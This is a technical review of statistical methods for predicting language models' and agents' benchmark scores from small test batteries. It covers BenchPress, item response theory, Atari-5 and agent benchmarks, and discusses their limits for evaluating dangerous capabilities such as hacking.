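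When Ye and colleagues held out records at random, R² was above 95% and the root-mean-square error was below 5 points. That was an easy test, because the training data could include a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples when the network had to predict its score with two. In a harder version, they held out every result of certain model families on certain tasks, and R² fell to 86%. The training data still included other families' results on those tasks and the held-out families' results on other tasks, so the 86% applies to tests that are new to one family but have already been run on several others.

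Some of the errors would matter in safety work. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. The network also tended to overestimate ability, and it sometimes predicted a sudden jump that never came, which an evaluator would count as a false alarm.

Ye and colleagues then looked for a "small-bench", a battery from which they could predict a new model family's results on all the other tasks. They compared their candidates with BIG-bench Hard, a popular set of 24 tasks that earlier researchers had picked for their difficulty. The best of 5,000 random batteries of eight tasks was as informative as BIG-bench Hard. Sixteen tasks drawn at random also matched it, so the search roughly halved the number of tasks needed. Difficult tasks turned out to be poor predictors of results on the rest.

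Greedy selection was less reliable here than in Smola's matrices. Adding a task sometimes made the predictions worse, and at 42 tasks the greedy battery predicted less well than the best of 5,000 random batteries. One likely reason is that the search scored each battery on a single held-out family, while the final evaluation averaged over 30 ways of holding families out. Clustering did as well as the best random battery or better, even though it chose tasks without using prediction error. It improved when Ye and colleagues allowed only tasks that had often appeared in good random batteries. That supports the lesson of A, B and C, that a battery needs tasks that predict well and differ from each other. With only six model families, though, the finer rankings of the methods are uncertain.

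### Five games to stand for 57

The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of Atari games that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, and training an algorithm on all 57 standard games takes a lot of compute. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for five games that could predict an algorithm's median score over the whole set. They used published results for 62 algorithms, and 56 of the games had enough scores to be candidates. Those 56 games form about 3.8 million sets of five, few enough to check them all in about an hour on a 12-core machine. There are over 9,000 times as many sets of ten, so they built their ten-game battery by keeping the best five games and adding five more.

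| Battery | R² | Approximate error in the median score |
|---|---|---|
| One game from Atari-5 | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Another five games, none in Atari-5 | 0.972 | 14.3% |
| Seven games from an early deep-learning paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

Avoiding a bad battery matters more than finding the best one. The seven games in the last row had become a common choice without anyone testing how well they represented the rest, and a single well-chosen game predicts better than all seven. But five entirely different games do nearly as well as Atari-5.

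These figures come from the same algorithms that guided the search, so they probably overstate the battery's accuracy a little. Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on four algorithms from a later paper. It underestimated all four median scores, by 18.9% on average, perhaps because that paper used different game settings. It put only one pair of algorithms in the wrong order, so it was much better at ranking algorithms than at predicting their scores.

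Predicting individual games is harder than predicting the median. Atari-5 explained 71.5% of the variance in scores across all the games, but it predicted scores poorly on hard-exploration games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an algorithm must take many correct steps before it earns any reward. Many algorithms scored no better than random play on these games, and because of this floor effect, a search for good predictors will tend to leave out the hardest tests. Aitchison and colleagues advise running the hard-exploration games separately when they matter. The hardest tests are often the reason to evaluate dangerous capabilities, so evaluators would need to run them separately too.

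### Does careful choice beat random choice?

Careful choice helps most when the battery is very small. On MMLU, Smola found that one well-chosen subject explained 86.0% of the variance in the others, compared with 75.1% for a random subject. With five subjects, the figures were 91.9% and 89.0%. Across 11 matrices and batteries of three, five and ten benchmarks, choosing by facility location was significantly better than choosing at random in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. Random choice does so well because almost any handful of ordinary benchmarks will measure the general factor. In *SimBA* (2025), a simple predictor made negligible errors on MMLU using only one of its datasets.

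The advantage of choosing tasks carefully also depends on knowing which results to predict. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen battery predicted that group no better than a random battery did. A battery tuned to existing cyber tests therefore has no proven advantage over a random one for a new kind of test.

More researchers have studied the easier problem of shortening a single benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared six selection methods with random choice on 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On the agent benchmarks, a random 10% of the tasks gave a mean error of 5.5 points, while Anchor Points, a method that clusters tasks by past results, gave 7.8.

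Random choice is usually good but occasionally very bad. Language models tend to fail on the same tasks, so if the sample happens to be easy, nearly every model looks too strong. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and the share of models that solve a task varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. If evaluators draw 20 tasks at random, the average score of all the models will be off by a typical amount of

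√[(200 − 20) / (20 × 199)] × 30 = 6.4 points

About one draw of tasks in 20 will then be off by 12.5 points or more. Testing more models doesn't help, because they all get the same easy or hard tasks. Such a shift may change a decision based on a threshold, even if the models' ranking stays the same.

Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with a randomised search called BestRand. They run a few cheap models on a pool of tasks, draw many random subsets from the pool, and keep the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. On the agent benchmarks, this cut the mean error from 5.5 to 4.8 points for subsets containing 10% of the tasks. The average gain is modest, and the main benefit is fewer very bad subsets.

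Another way to choose questions is item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each agent an ability and each question a difficulty. A common version predicts the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong agents from weak ones. The Fisher information of a question, a²P(1 − P), measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of ability. With a = 2, it is 1 when ability equals difficulty and only 0.07 when ability is two units higher. A question is therefore most useful when the agent has an even chance of getting it right.

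*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found no reliable advantage in choosing the most informative questions over choosing questions at random. It applied a neural version of item response theory to 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 ordinary benchmarks, then tested whether a subset of the questions could recover the models' ranking on the full set. With 1,000 questions, the ranking from the better of its two selection rules had a Kendall's τ of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.99 for random questions.

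That target is easy to reach. He scored each subset with the same fitted model and question difficulties that produced the full ranking, and the subset's questions had also counted towards that ranking. Random sets of just 50 questions reached a τ of about 0.87. The full ranking was also uncertain, since the fitted model could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with 95% confidence.

Mandujano Reyes attributes the result to this target rather than to the selection rules, which seems only partly right. An easy target explains why random questions did well, but not why chosen questions did worse. With 200 questions, his other rule reached a τ of only 0.64, against 0.96 for random questions. That rule measures information at a single level of ability, so it probably picked questions that are poor at measuring models far above or below that level.

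The result doesn't show that random questions predict a different test just as well. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the underlying method, compared their subsets with human ratings of the models, but Mandujano Reyes could not reconstruct those ratings for several of the older models. His experiment also didn't involve choosing between whole tests.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dangerous capabilities. It covers six safety benchmarks. Five measure whether models behave safely when given harmful or risky prompts, and the sixth, WMDP-Bio, is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge associated with bioweapons. The paper compares random questions with fixed subsets and with adaptive selection (also used by Krumdick and colleagues), which picks each question based on the model's earlier answers. The table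 gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) with the full benchmark for ten held-out models, averaged over many splits.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Adaptive | Best fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (harmful requests) | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| WMDP-Bio | 234 of 1,273 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
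| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The fixed-subset column is biased towards careful choice, because it shows the best of five methods in each row. Even so, careful choice has only a small advantage on WMDP-Bio, and random questions do clearly better on SafetyBench. Here too, each subset was used to predict results on its own benchmark, and multiple-choice questions are cheap to run anyway. Spagliardi and colleagues did not test agents, so their results don't show whether careful choice would help with long cyberattack tasks.

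### When tests differ in cost

A limit of k tests makes sense only if every test costs about the same. With a budget in dollars, a cheap near-copy can be a better choice than the original. Suppose test A in the earlier example costs $1,000 to run, B costs $100 and C costs $150, and the budget is $1,000. The best pair without a budget, A and C, costs $1,150, which is over the limit. A alone uses the whole budget and explains 64% of the variance. B and C together cost $250 and explain 69%.

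The usual method is to add the affordable test with the largest gain per dollar until nothing else fits. Here it selects B and then C. Used alone, this rule can produce a much worse battery than the budget allows. If the only choices were a $10 test that explains 2% and a $1,000 test that explains 64%, the rule would select the $10 test for its better ratio, which could leave too little money for the other. The remedy is to compare the finished battery with the best single affordable test and keep whichever is better. For facility location, this guarantees at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best possible value.

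Smola tested this on MMLU, where subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, with a limit of 1% of all the questions. Subjects selected by gain per question explained 83.6% of the variance in the other subjects' scores, compared with 70.7% for randomly selected subjects. Facility location without regard to length explained only 37.3%, because its early choices were too long for the limit. Taking the shortest subjects first also worked well, so much of the gain came from avoiding long subjects.

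The cost of a test also depends on which agent is being tested. The median run on Zero Energy cost more than twice as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a battery that fits the budget for one agent may be too expensive for another.

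## How accurately does a small battery predict a model's other scores?

On ordinary benchmarks, BenchPress can predict a typical score to within about five points from five of a model's other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built this predictor on their sparse public matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The matrix includes CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, but the headline errors combine results from all the benchmarks, so applying them to dangerous-capability tests would be an extrapolation.

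### Two numbers for each model

BenchPress relies on the matrix being approximately rank 2. This means that, once the scores are on a common scale, you can roughly rebuild all of them from two numbers for each model (u₁ and u₂) and two weights for each benchmark (v₁ and v₂):

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

If that holds, a few benchmarks are enough to estimate a new model's two numbers, and the other scores follow from them.

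Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores and predicted them using one factor, two factors, three factors and so on. The error was lowest with two. Adding factors always improved the fit to the visible scores, but factors beyond the second mostly fit noise. This result might have come from copying scores from closely related models, so they repeated the test with the newest 17 models removed from the training data. Two factors were still best on the scale that BenchPress uses. On raw scores, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

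They also took blocks of the matrix with no missing scores and measured how much of the variation between models the leading factors explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are high partly because the blocks are so small. A block with four benchmarks has at most four factors, so the top two must explain at least half the variation even if the scores are unrelated. A block with six models has at most five factors once the averages are subtracted, so the top two must explain at least 40%. The table is better evidence for one dominant factor than for exactly two, since the second adds only 6 to 13 percentage points.

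The first factor is the general factor. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it, and frontier models score highest on it while small or old models score lowest. The second factor has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. CyberGym, a hacking test, is near the mathematics end, so hacking tests don't necessarily group with coding tests.

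### How BenchPress fills in a score

The predictor has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its logit, ln(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that going from 90% to 93% counts as much as going from 50% to 60%.
2. Standardise each benchmark's known scores.
3. Predict each missing score as the model's average standardised score plus a correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.
4. Reverse the second and first steps to get back to percentages.

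Zeng and Papailiopoulos include two more terms in the third step, an overall average and an average for each benchmark, but standardising has already set both to zero. The program finds the u's and v's that minimise the squared errors on the known scores plus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the u's and v's. This penalty keeps the correction small when a model has few known scores. The program solves for the models' numbers with the benchmarks' weights held fixed, then solves for the weights with the numbers held fixed, and repeats. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

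In an invented example, a model's average standardised score is 0.9, its two numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, and the target benchmark's weights are −0.5 and −0.2. The correction is (0.6 × −0.5) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.4, so the predicted standardised score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the benchmark's logits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that converts to 62%. The model's average alone would have given 71%.

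BenchPress converts scores to logits, but the logit of 0% is minus infinity, so it first raises zero scores slightly. The size of that increase would affect the predictions a lot on a dangerous-capability test where many agents score zero. Raising the zeros to 1% gives a logit of −4.6, while raising them to 0.1% gives −6.9, and no data can show which is right.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. The median absolute error was 4.63 points. Models in the matrix have 31 known scores on average, so BenchPress usually had about 15 of a model's scores to predict from, far more than a small battery would provide. Some of the error is unavoidable, because repeating an evaluation can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different evaluation software can change it by more than 5.

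Typical prediction error varied about 40-fold between models in the matrix. Predictions were usually more accurate for strong models than for weak ones, which is encouraging for predicting frontier models' scores.

BenchPress also ranks models fairly well. It put 83.8% of all pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. It did worse at identifying the highest-scoring models, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about most. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top 10% contained only 72.4% of the models that were really in the top 10%.

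The method also works on other collections of scores, although low errors there can be misleading. The table compares the method with a baseline that predicts each benchmark's median score for every model.

| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | BenchPress error (points) | Benchmark-median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a public leaderboard | 83 × 207 | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| Every Eval Ever, a shared database of results | 653 × 498 | 2.89 | 7.00 |

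BenchPress's errors on the two matrices are almost the same, but BenchPress cut the error by 59% on the second matrix and by only 30% on the first. Scores on HELM are easy to guess, so an error of 2.87 points there is less impressive.

### The five-benchmark battery

The greedy search by Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these five benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
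- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions
- Codeforces, a rating from programming contests
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles

BenchPress predicted a model's scorecard with a median error of 3.93 points from its scores on these five, or from as many of those scores as were available. A greedy search of 25 cheap benchmarks selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a code-editing test called Aider Polyglot, and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026, which gave an error of 4.55 points. Checking all 53,130 possible sets of five from that list lowered the error only to 4.47.

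Errors are likely to be larger in practice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the battery using the same matrix on which they measured its error, so some of its success is luck. They say that error isn't an estimate of how a fixed battery would do elsewhere, and that anyone with a different matrix should redo the search.

The reported median error of 3.93 points also includes the battery's own scores, counted as predictions with zero error. The five benchmarks in the battery account for at most 5 × 84 = 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%. If all 420 were present, the reported median would be the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted. Assuming those errors follow a bell curve, their median would be about 5 points.

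The zeros probably also influenced the choice of benchmarks. Codeforces ratings can run into the thousands, so a typical error in predicting one is probably much larger than four points. Adding Codeforces to the battery sets all of those errors to zero. In a repeat of the search that used percentage errors, which don't depend on the units, Codeforces was not among the first ten choices. Its place in the battery may therefore have more to do with its units than with how well programming contests predict other skills.

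### Models released later

In practice, evaluators want to predict the scores of a model that didn't exist when they built the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this with 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. They then gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the others.

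The median prediction error was 9.20 points after one score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. The five-score result is the paper's most useful accuracy figure because it uses random scores rather than a battery chosen in hindsight. It therefore doesn't test the chosen battery, which could predict more accurately than five random scores.

The ten-score result greatly understates the prediction error because, here too, revealed scores count as zero error. For a model with 21 known scores, the fewest that would qualify, revealing ten leaves 11 to predict, so the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 prediction errors. For a model with 40 known scores, the median would fall at about the 33rd percentile of the prediction errors. The distortion is smaller with five revealed scores, where the median for the 40-score model would fall at about the 43rd percentile.

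This experiment tests prediction for new models but not for new tests, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any hidden score that BenchPress couldn't predict.

### Sixteen questions instead of five benchmarks

Krumdick and colleagues avoided many of these problems by running the tests themselves. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Every model answered every question in the same evaluation software, so there are no differences in how developers ran the tests. They scored predictions only on questions the predictor had not seen, so a revealed answer never counts as a perfect prediction.

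Their predictor uses a multidimensional version of item response theory. Instead of a single ability, each model has a general ability g and two more specific abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Besides its difficulty b and discrimination a, each question has two loadings, k₁ and k₂, which measure how much it draws on each specific ability. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(g + θ₁k₁ + θ₂k₂ − b)))

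Suppose a model has g = 1, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.5, and two questions both have a = 2 and b = 1.2. Besides general ability, the first question draws only on θ₁ and the second only on θ₂, each with a loading of 0.8. The model has a 60% chance of getting the first right and a 23% chance of getting the second right. With general ability alone, the formula would give 40% for both.

The program learns the questions' difficulty and loadings from the answers of 55 training models. It sets a new model's initial abilities to the training models' averages and updates them after each answer. It then picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the target tasks. Picking the question with the most Fisher information instead can select questions that measure an ability the target tasks hardly use. To calculate the reduction in uncertainty, the program needs the difficulty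 and loadings of the target questions, so it also uses the training models' answers to those questions.

The mean error on the 112 held-out tasks was below 7 points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128, so eight times as many questions reduced it by only about a point. Part of the reason is that the "true" scores are uncertain too, since each one comes from 128 questions. If a model's real success rate is 50%, its measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128), or 4.4 points. Even a perfect prediction of the real rate would miss that model's measured score by 3.5 points on average.

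Krumdick and colleagues cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to about 22,000 by taking each question's expected length into account.

However, the held-out tasks were often similar to the tasks that supplied the questions. The 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, and 57 of the tasks are MMLU subjects. The researchers split the tasks at random, so a model might answer questions on college biology and then be scored on high-school biology. The tasks closest to dangerous capabilities are quizzes on virology and on chemical toxicity and safety, which test knowledge but don't require a model to carry anything out.

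The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now include all the leading systems. In a small check limited to one model and short questions, Krumdick and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on eight tasks to predict its scores on eight others, and found that the predictions were not significantly less accurate when it reasoned. They warn that long tasks involving planning or tool use may need abilities that WILD doesn't measure well, and a network attack is that kind of task.

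### How much of this is overall ability?

Two tests can predict each other well without having any specific skill in common. Suppose their standardised scores are

X = 0.8g + 0.6e and Y = 0.8g + 0.6f

where g is overall ability, and e and f are unrelated to g and to each other. All three have a standard deviation of 1, so X and Y do too (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and each test has a correlation of 0.8 with overall ability. The correlation between X and Y is the average of their product. Every term in that product containing e or f averages out to zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

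Overall ability (g) alone could produce a correlation of 0.64 between a coding test and a hacking test if each had a correlation of 0.8 with g, so the 0.64 doesn't show that both tests need the same programming skills. To check for a more specific shared skill, you can calculate the correlation that remains after removing g. If the two tests instead had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the remaining correlation would be (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44, which would be some evidence of a shared skill.

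Overall ability still helps predict Y, but only up to a limit. X explains 0.64², or 41%, of the variance in Y, and the average of five tests like X would explain 58%. Even an unlimited number of such tests couldn't explain more than 64%, because the rest of the variance is unrelated to overall ability. If scores on Y have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error can't fall below 12 points. For a dangerous skill with a correlation of only 0.3 with overall ability, the limit would be 9% of the variance, and the typical error would stay above 19 points no matter how many general tests the battery included.

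The limit is even tighter when the models are similar in ability. Suppose evaluators look only at frontier models, and their overall ability varies half as much. The correlation between X and Y then drops from 0.64 to 0.31, although neither test has changed.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise several earlier studies which found that a few factors account for most of the differences between language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 27 tasks and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a few capability measures built from standard benchmarks to predict results on other tests. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*, found a general factor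 and a second one linked to the developer. Similarly, Claude models take four of the top five places on the second factor in the BenchPress matrix. In WILD, Krumdick and colleagues found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

Comparing BenchPress with cruder predictors shows how much overall ability contributes. The figures below are median errors, as a percentage of the true score, from the test that hid half of each model's scores. All four methods used logits.

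| Predictor | Information used | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | Nothing about the model | 15.56% |
| Model average | The model's average standardised score | 11.83% |
| One factor | One number for the model and one weight for each benchmark | 10.12% |
| BenchPress | The model average and a two-factor correction | 7.77% |

BenchPress reduces the error by 7.8 percentage points compared with the benchmark average. The model average achieves 48% of that reduction, and one-factor non-negative matrix factorisation achieves 70%. These shares are rough because the methods differ in other ways. The model average can also understate the overall ability of strong models. Scores are standardised against the models tested on each benchmark, so a frontier model reported mainly on benchmarks used only for frontier models will look average. Overall ability therefore probably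 accounts for more than half of BenchPress's improvement, but some of the improvement clearly comes from something other than overall ability.

BenchPress has a median absolute error of 4.63 points, compared with 10.04 for predicting each benchmark's average score. The benchmark average uses no information about the model being tested, so a fairer baseline is the model's own average, which has an error of 8.19 points without the logit conversion.

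For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other benchmark in the same category, such as all other mathematics tests, and found no detectable change in prediction accuracy. This also suggests that predictions don't depend heavily on skills specific to one category. Accuracy did fall when they removed all benchmarks with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target, whatever their subject.

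Such high correlations can be misleading when few models have taken both tests. GDPval, a test of professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a web-search test, but that figure is based on only five models. With five models, about seven in every 100 unrelated tests would have a correlation of 0.85 or stronger with the target, positive or negative, by chance.

WILD gives a more direct comparison, because Krumdick and colleagues also fitted a model with a single ability. After 16 questions, it predicted about as well as their three-ability model. An error below 7 points from 16 questions therefore requires little more than a good estimate of overall ability. Specific abilities became useful with more data, and after 128 questions the three-ability model had the lower error on every task.

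Adding specific abilities also helped with unusual models. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, was the hardest to predict, and this reduced its prediction error considerably, even with 16 questions. A model trained mainly for hacking might be hard to predict for the same reason, and a battery of general tests would underestimate what it could do.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's missing score from its known scores and the results of five similar models. When the names of the models and benchmarks were hidden, its median error was 4.70 points, almost the same as BenchPress's. The error fell to 3.50 points when the names were visible. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 infer what the benchmarks require, or they may have let it recall published scores, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A newly built dangerous-capability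 test would have no published scores to recall.

### When most of the matrix is empty

The choice of predictor matters little when every model has a score on every test, but it can matter a lot when most scores are missing. The newest comparison is in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, by Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026). They trained MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills gaps in tables, on more than a million artificial matrices and then applied it to real ones without further training. These included the four matrices of ordinary benchmark scores that Smola had released.

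The comparison method was kernel ridge regression, the predictor from Smola's work. It uses earlier models' scores to estimate the correlations between all tests, then uses those correlations to turn battery scores into predictions. With a battery of one test, the predicted standardised score is very nearly the standardised battery score multiplied by the estimated correlation. If the true correlation is 0.4 but the estimate from a handful of earlier models is 0.9, the method predicts 1.8 instead of 0.8 for a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the battery. With more tests, the method also has to correct for the overlap between them, which can magnify such errors.

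Saha and colleagues held out a tenth of the models at a time and used those models' scores on up to 15 selected tests to predict their scores on the rest. The table shows the root-mean-square error with 15 tests, in standard deviations of each test's scores.

| Matrix | Models × tests | Cells filled | Kernel ridge | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.271 | 0.290 |
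| MTEB, for text-embedding models | 263 × 56 | 77.3% | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| Nine collections merged | 118 × 114 | 31.1% | 0.717 | 0.608 |
| BenchPress, an earlier version | 83 × 49 | 33.8% | 1.179 | 0.907 |

On the nearly complete matrices, the simple method was as good as the neural network or slightly better. On the BenchPress matrix, kernel ridge did little better than predicting each test's average, even with 15 tests in the battery. MatrixFormer's error was 23% lower, but at 0.907 standard deviations it was still large. This is partly because two-thirds of the cells are empty, so a battery of 15 tests doesn't provide 15 scores for every model. Saha and colleagues also included models with no revealed scores when they calculated the error.

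These errors were calculated on an older, smaller matrix, with a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, and for models whose other scores were all hidden, so they are hard to compare with the 4.63 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report. Saha and colleagues used the BenchPress matrix but not the BenchPress predictor, so their results don't show which of the two newer methods is better.

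A test with very few earlier results can distort the predictions for other tests. In one battery on the merged matrix, the seventh test had scores from only two earlier models, and those scores were close together, so their standard deviation was small. A new model scored 15 standard deviations above their average, and this extreme value distorted kernel ridge's predictions for other tests. Kernel ridge's error on the group that included this model rose to 1.41, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer. Zero Energy has published results for only three models, so it would be just as risky to include in a battery.

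## Does prediction hold for agents, and for tests that no model has taken?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from models answering questions. Many dangerous-capability evaluations test agents instead, and an agent's score also depends on its scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models in different scaffolds on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 19.5% with Terminus-2, a general-purpose one. An evaluator with only the Terminus-2 result would have underestimated what the model could do by nearly a third.

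Agent runs are also long and noisy, so a second attempt at the same task can easily have a different result. If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks and attempts each once, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Finally, few agents have taken any one test. The seven benchmarks that Ndzomga used from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had 13 to 38 agents each, whereas tinyBenchmarks drew on 319 models. All the results below come from ordinary benchmarks, a few of which test skills close to dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

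### Keeping agents in the right order

Ndzomga asked whether part of an agent benchmark can replace the whole when scaffolds and models change. Ndzomga added an eighth benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 command-line tasks and results for 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. Half of those agents appeared in the three and a half months after launch, and they used 17 new types of scaffold.

Ndzomga held out agents in five ways: one at a time, one at a time within a single scaffold, a random fifth at once, every agent with a particular scaffold, and agents that arrived later. Each time, Ndzomga chose the tasks without looking at the held-out agents.

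The rule that worked best keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, and it needs no search. In the simplest version of item response theory, a task with a 30% or 70% chance of success gives 84% as much information about ability as one with an even chance, while a task with a 5% chance gives 19%. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the shortened benchmark and the full one, averaged over the ways of holding agents out. The "greedy" and "random" batteries had the same number of tasks as the mid-range battery, which this rule selects.

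| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (web search and reasoning) | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO (programming olympiad) | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
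| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Without SciCode, the averages are 0.94 for the mid-range rule, 0.88 for random choice and 0.86 for greedy selection. Greedy selection did best on Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most agents. On the other benchmarks it had few agents to learn from, and it probably picked tasks that happened to suit those agents.

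Choosing the hardest tasks gave the worst results, with an average ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36. This is mostly because of the floor effect, but some very hard tasks are also faulty. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidates for problems such as a checker that required details missing from the instructions.

Testing on a new scaffold reduced the accuracy of predicted scores more than that of predicted rankings. With one agent held out at a time, the best selection rule for each benchmark gave an average ρ of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90. With a whole scaffold held out, ρ was 0.92 and R² was 0.65. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best rule for each benchmark was chosen in hindsight. Averaged over all the rules, ρ was 0.87 and R² was 0.50 for a new scaffold.

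The new scaffold may not be the main reason for the low R². Holding out a random fifth of the agents gave an even lower R², 0.54, although that split wasn't designed to introduce new scaffolds. On most of these benchmarks, a fifth is only three to eight agents, and R² is very unstable with so few. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rankings can still be predicted with a new scaffold than that a new scaffold makes score predictions much less accurate.

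The mid-range rule would save money for someone who wants a leaderboard. On the six benchmarks with usable cost data, it would cut the total of the median costs from $723 to about $276 per agent, assuming that every task in a benchmark costs the same. But Ndzomga advises against the rule when absolute claims about capability are needed, and judging whether an agent has crossed a safety threshold requires such a claim.

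The rule also excludes the tasks that matter most to a safety evaluator. Suppose a hacking test has 40 mid-range tasks and 30 that no earlier agent has solved. Two new agents each solve all 40, but one also solves 15 of the other 30. The shortened test gives both agents the same score. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in ability, because such a jump can quickly make the chosen tasks out of date. A new test that almost every agent fails would, like SciCode, have too few mid-range tasks for the rule to work.

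### Sixteen agents on 54 benchmarks

Shortening a benchmark is easier than predicting its scores from other benchmarks. Shi and colleagues studied the harder problem by running eight models, each in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own scaffold, on 54 benchmarks. These 16 agents attempted 6,627 tasks three times each, at a cost of more than $300,000. Every agent took every benchmark, so the score matrix has none of the gaps that make public scores hard to use.

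The researchers hid half of each agent's scores and predicted them with a method based on BenchPress. The method combines a two-factor prediction with regressions on the five benchmarks that best predict the target. The median error was 6.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.7 for predicting each benchmark's average. That is a 46% reduction, slightly less than the 54% that BenchPress achieved on public scores.

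Each agent still had 27 visible scores, so this test does not show how well a small battery would predict results. It also does not show how well the program would predict a new model's scores, because every model appears twice. When the program had to predict GPT-5.4's score with Codex, for example, its data included GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark with Terminus-2 about half the time. That second score is very informative, because the model matters much more than the scaffold. After adjusting for the benchmark and the scaffold, the gap between the best and worst models was 45 points, while the adjusted gap between scaffolds was 9. The error for a new model would probably be larger than 6.3 points.

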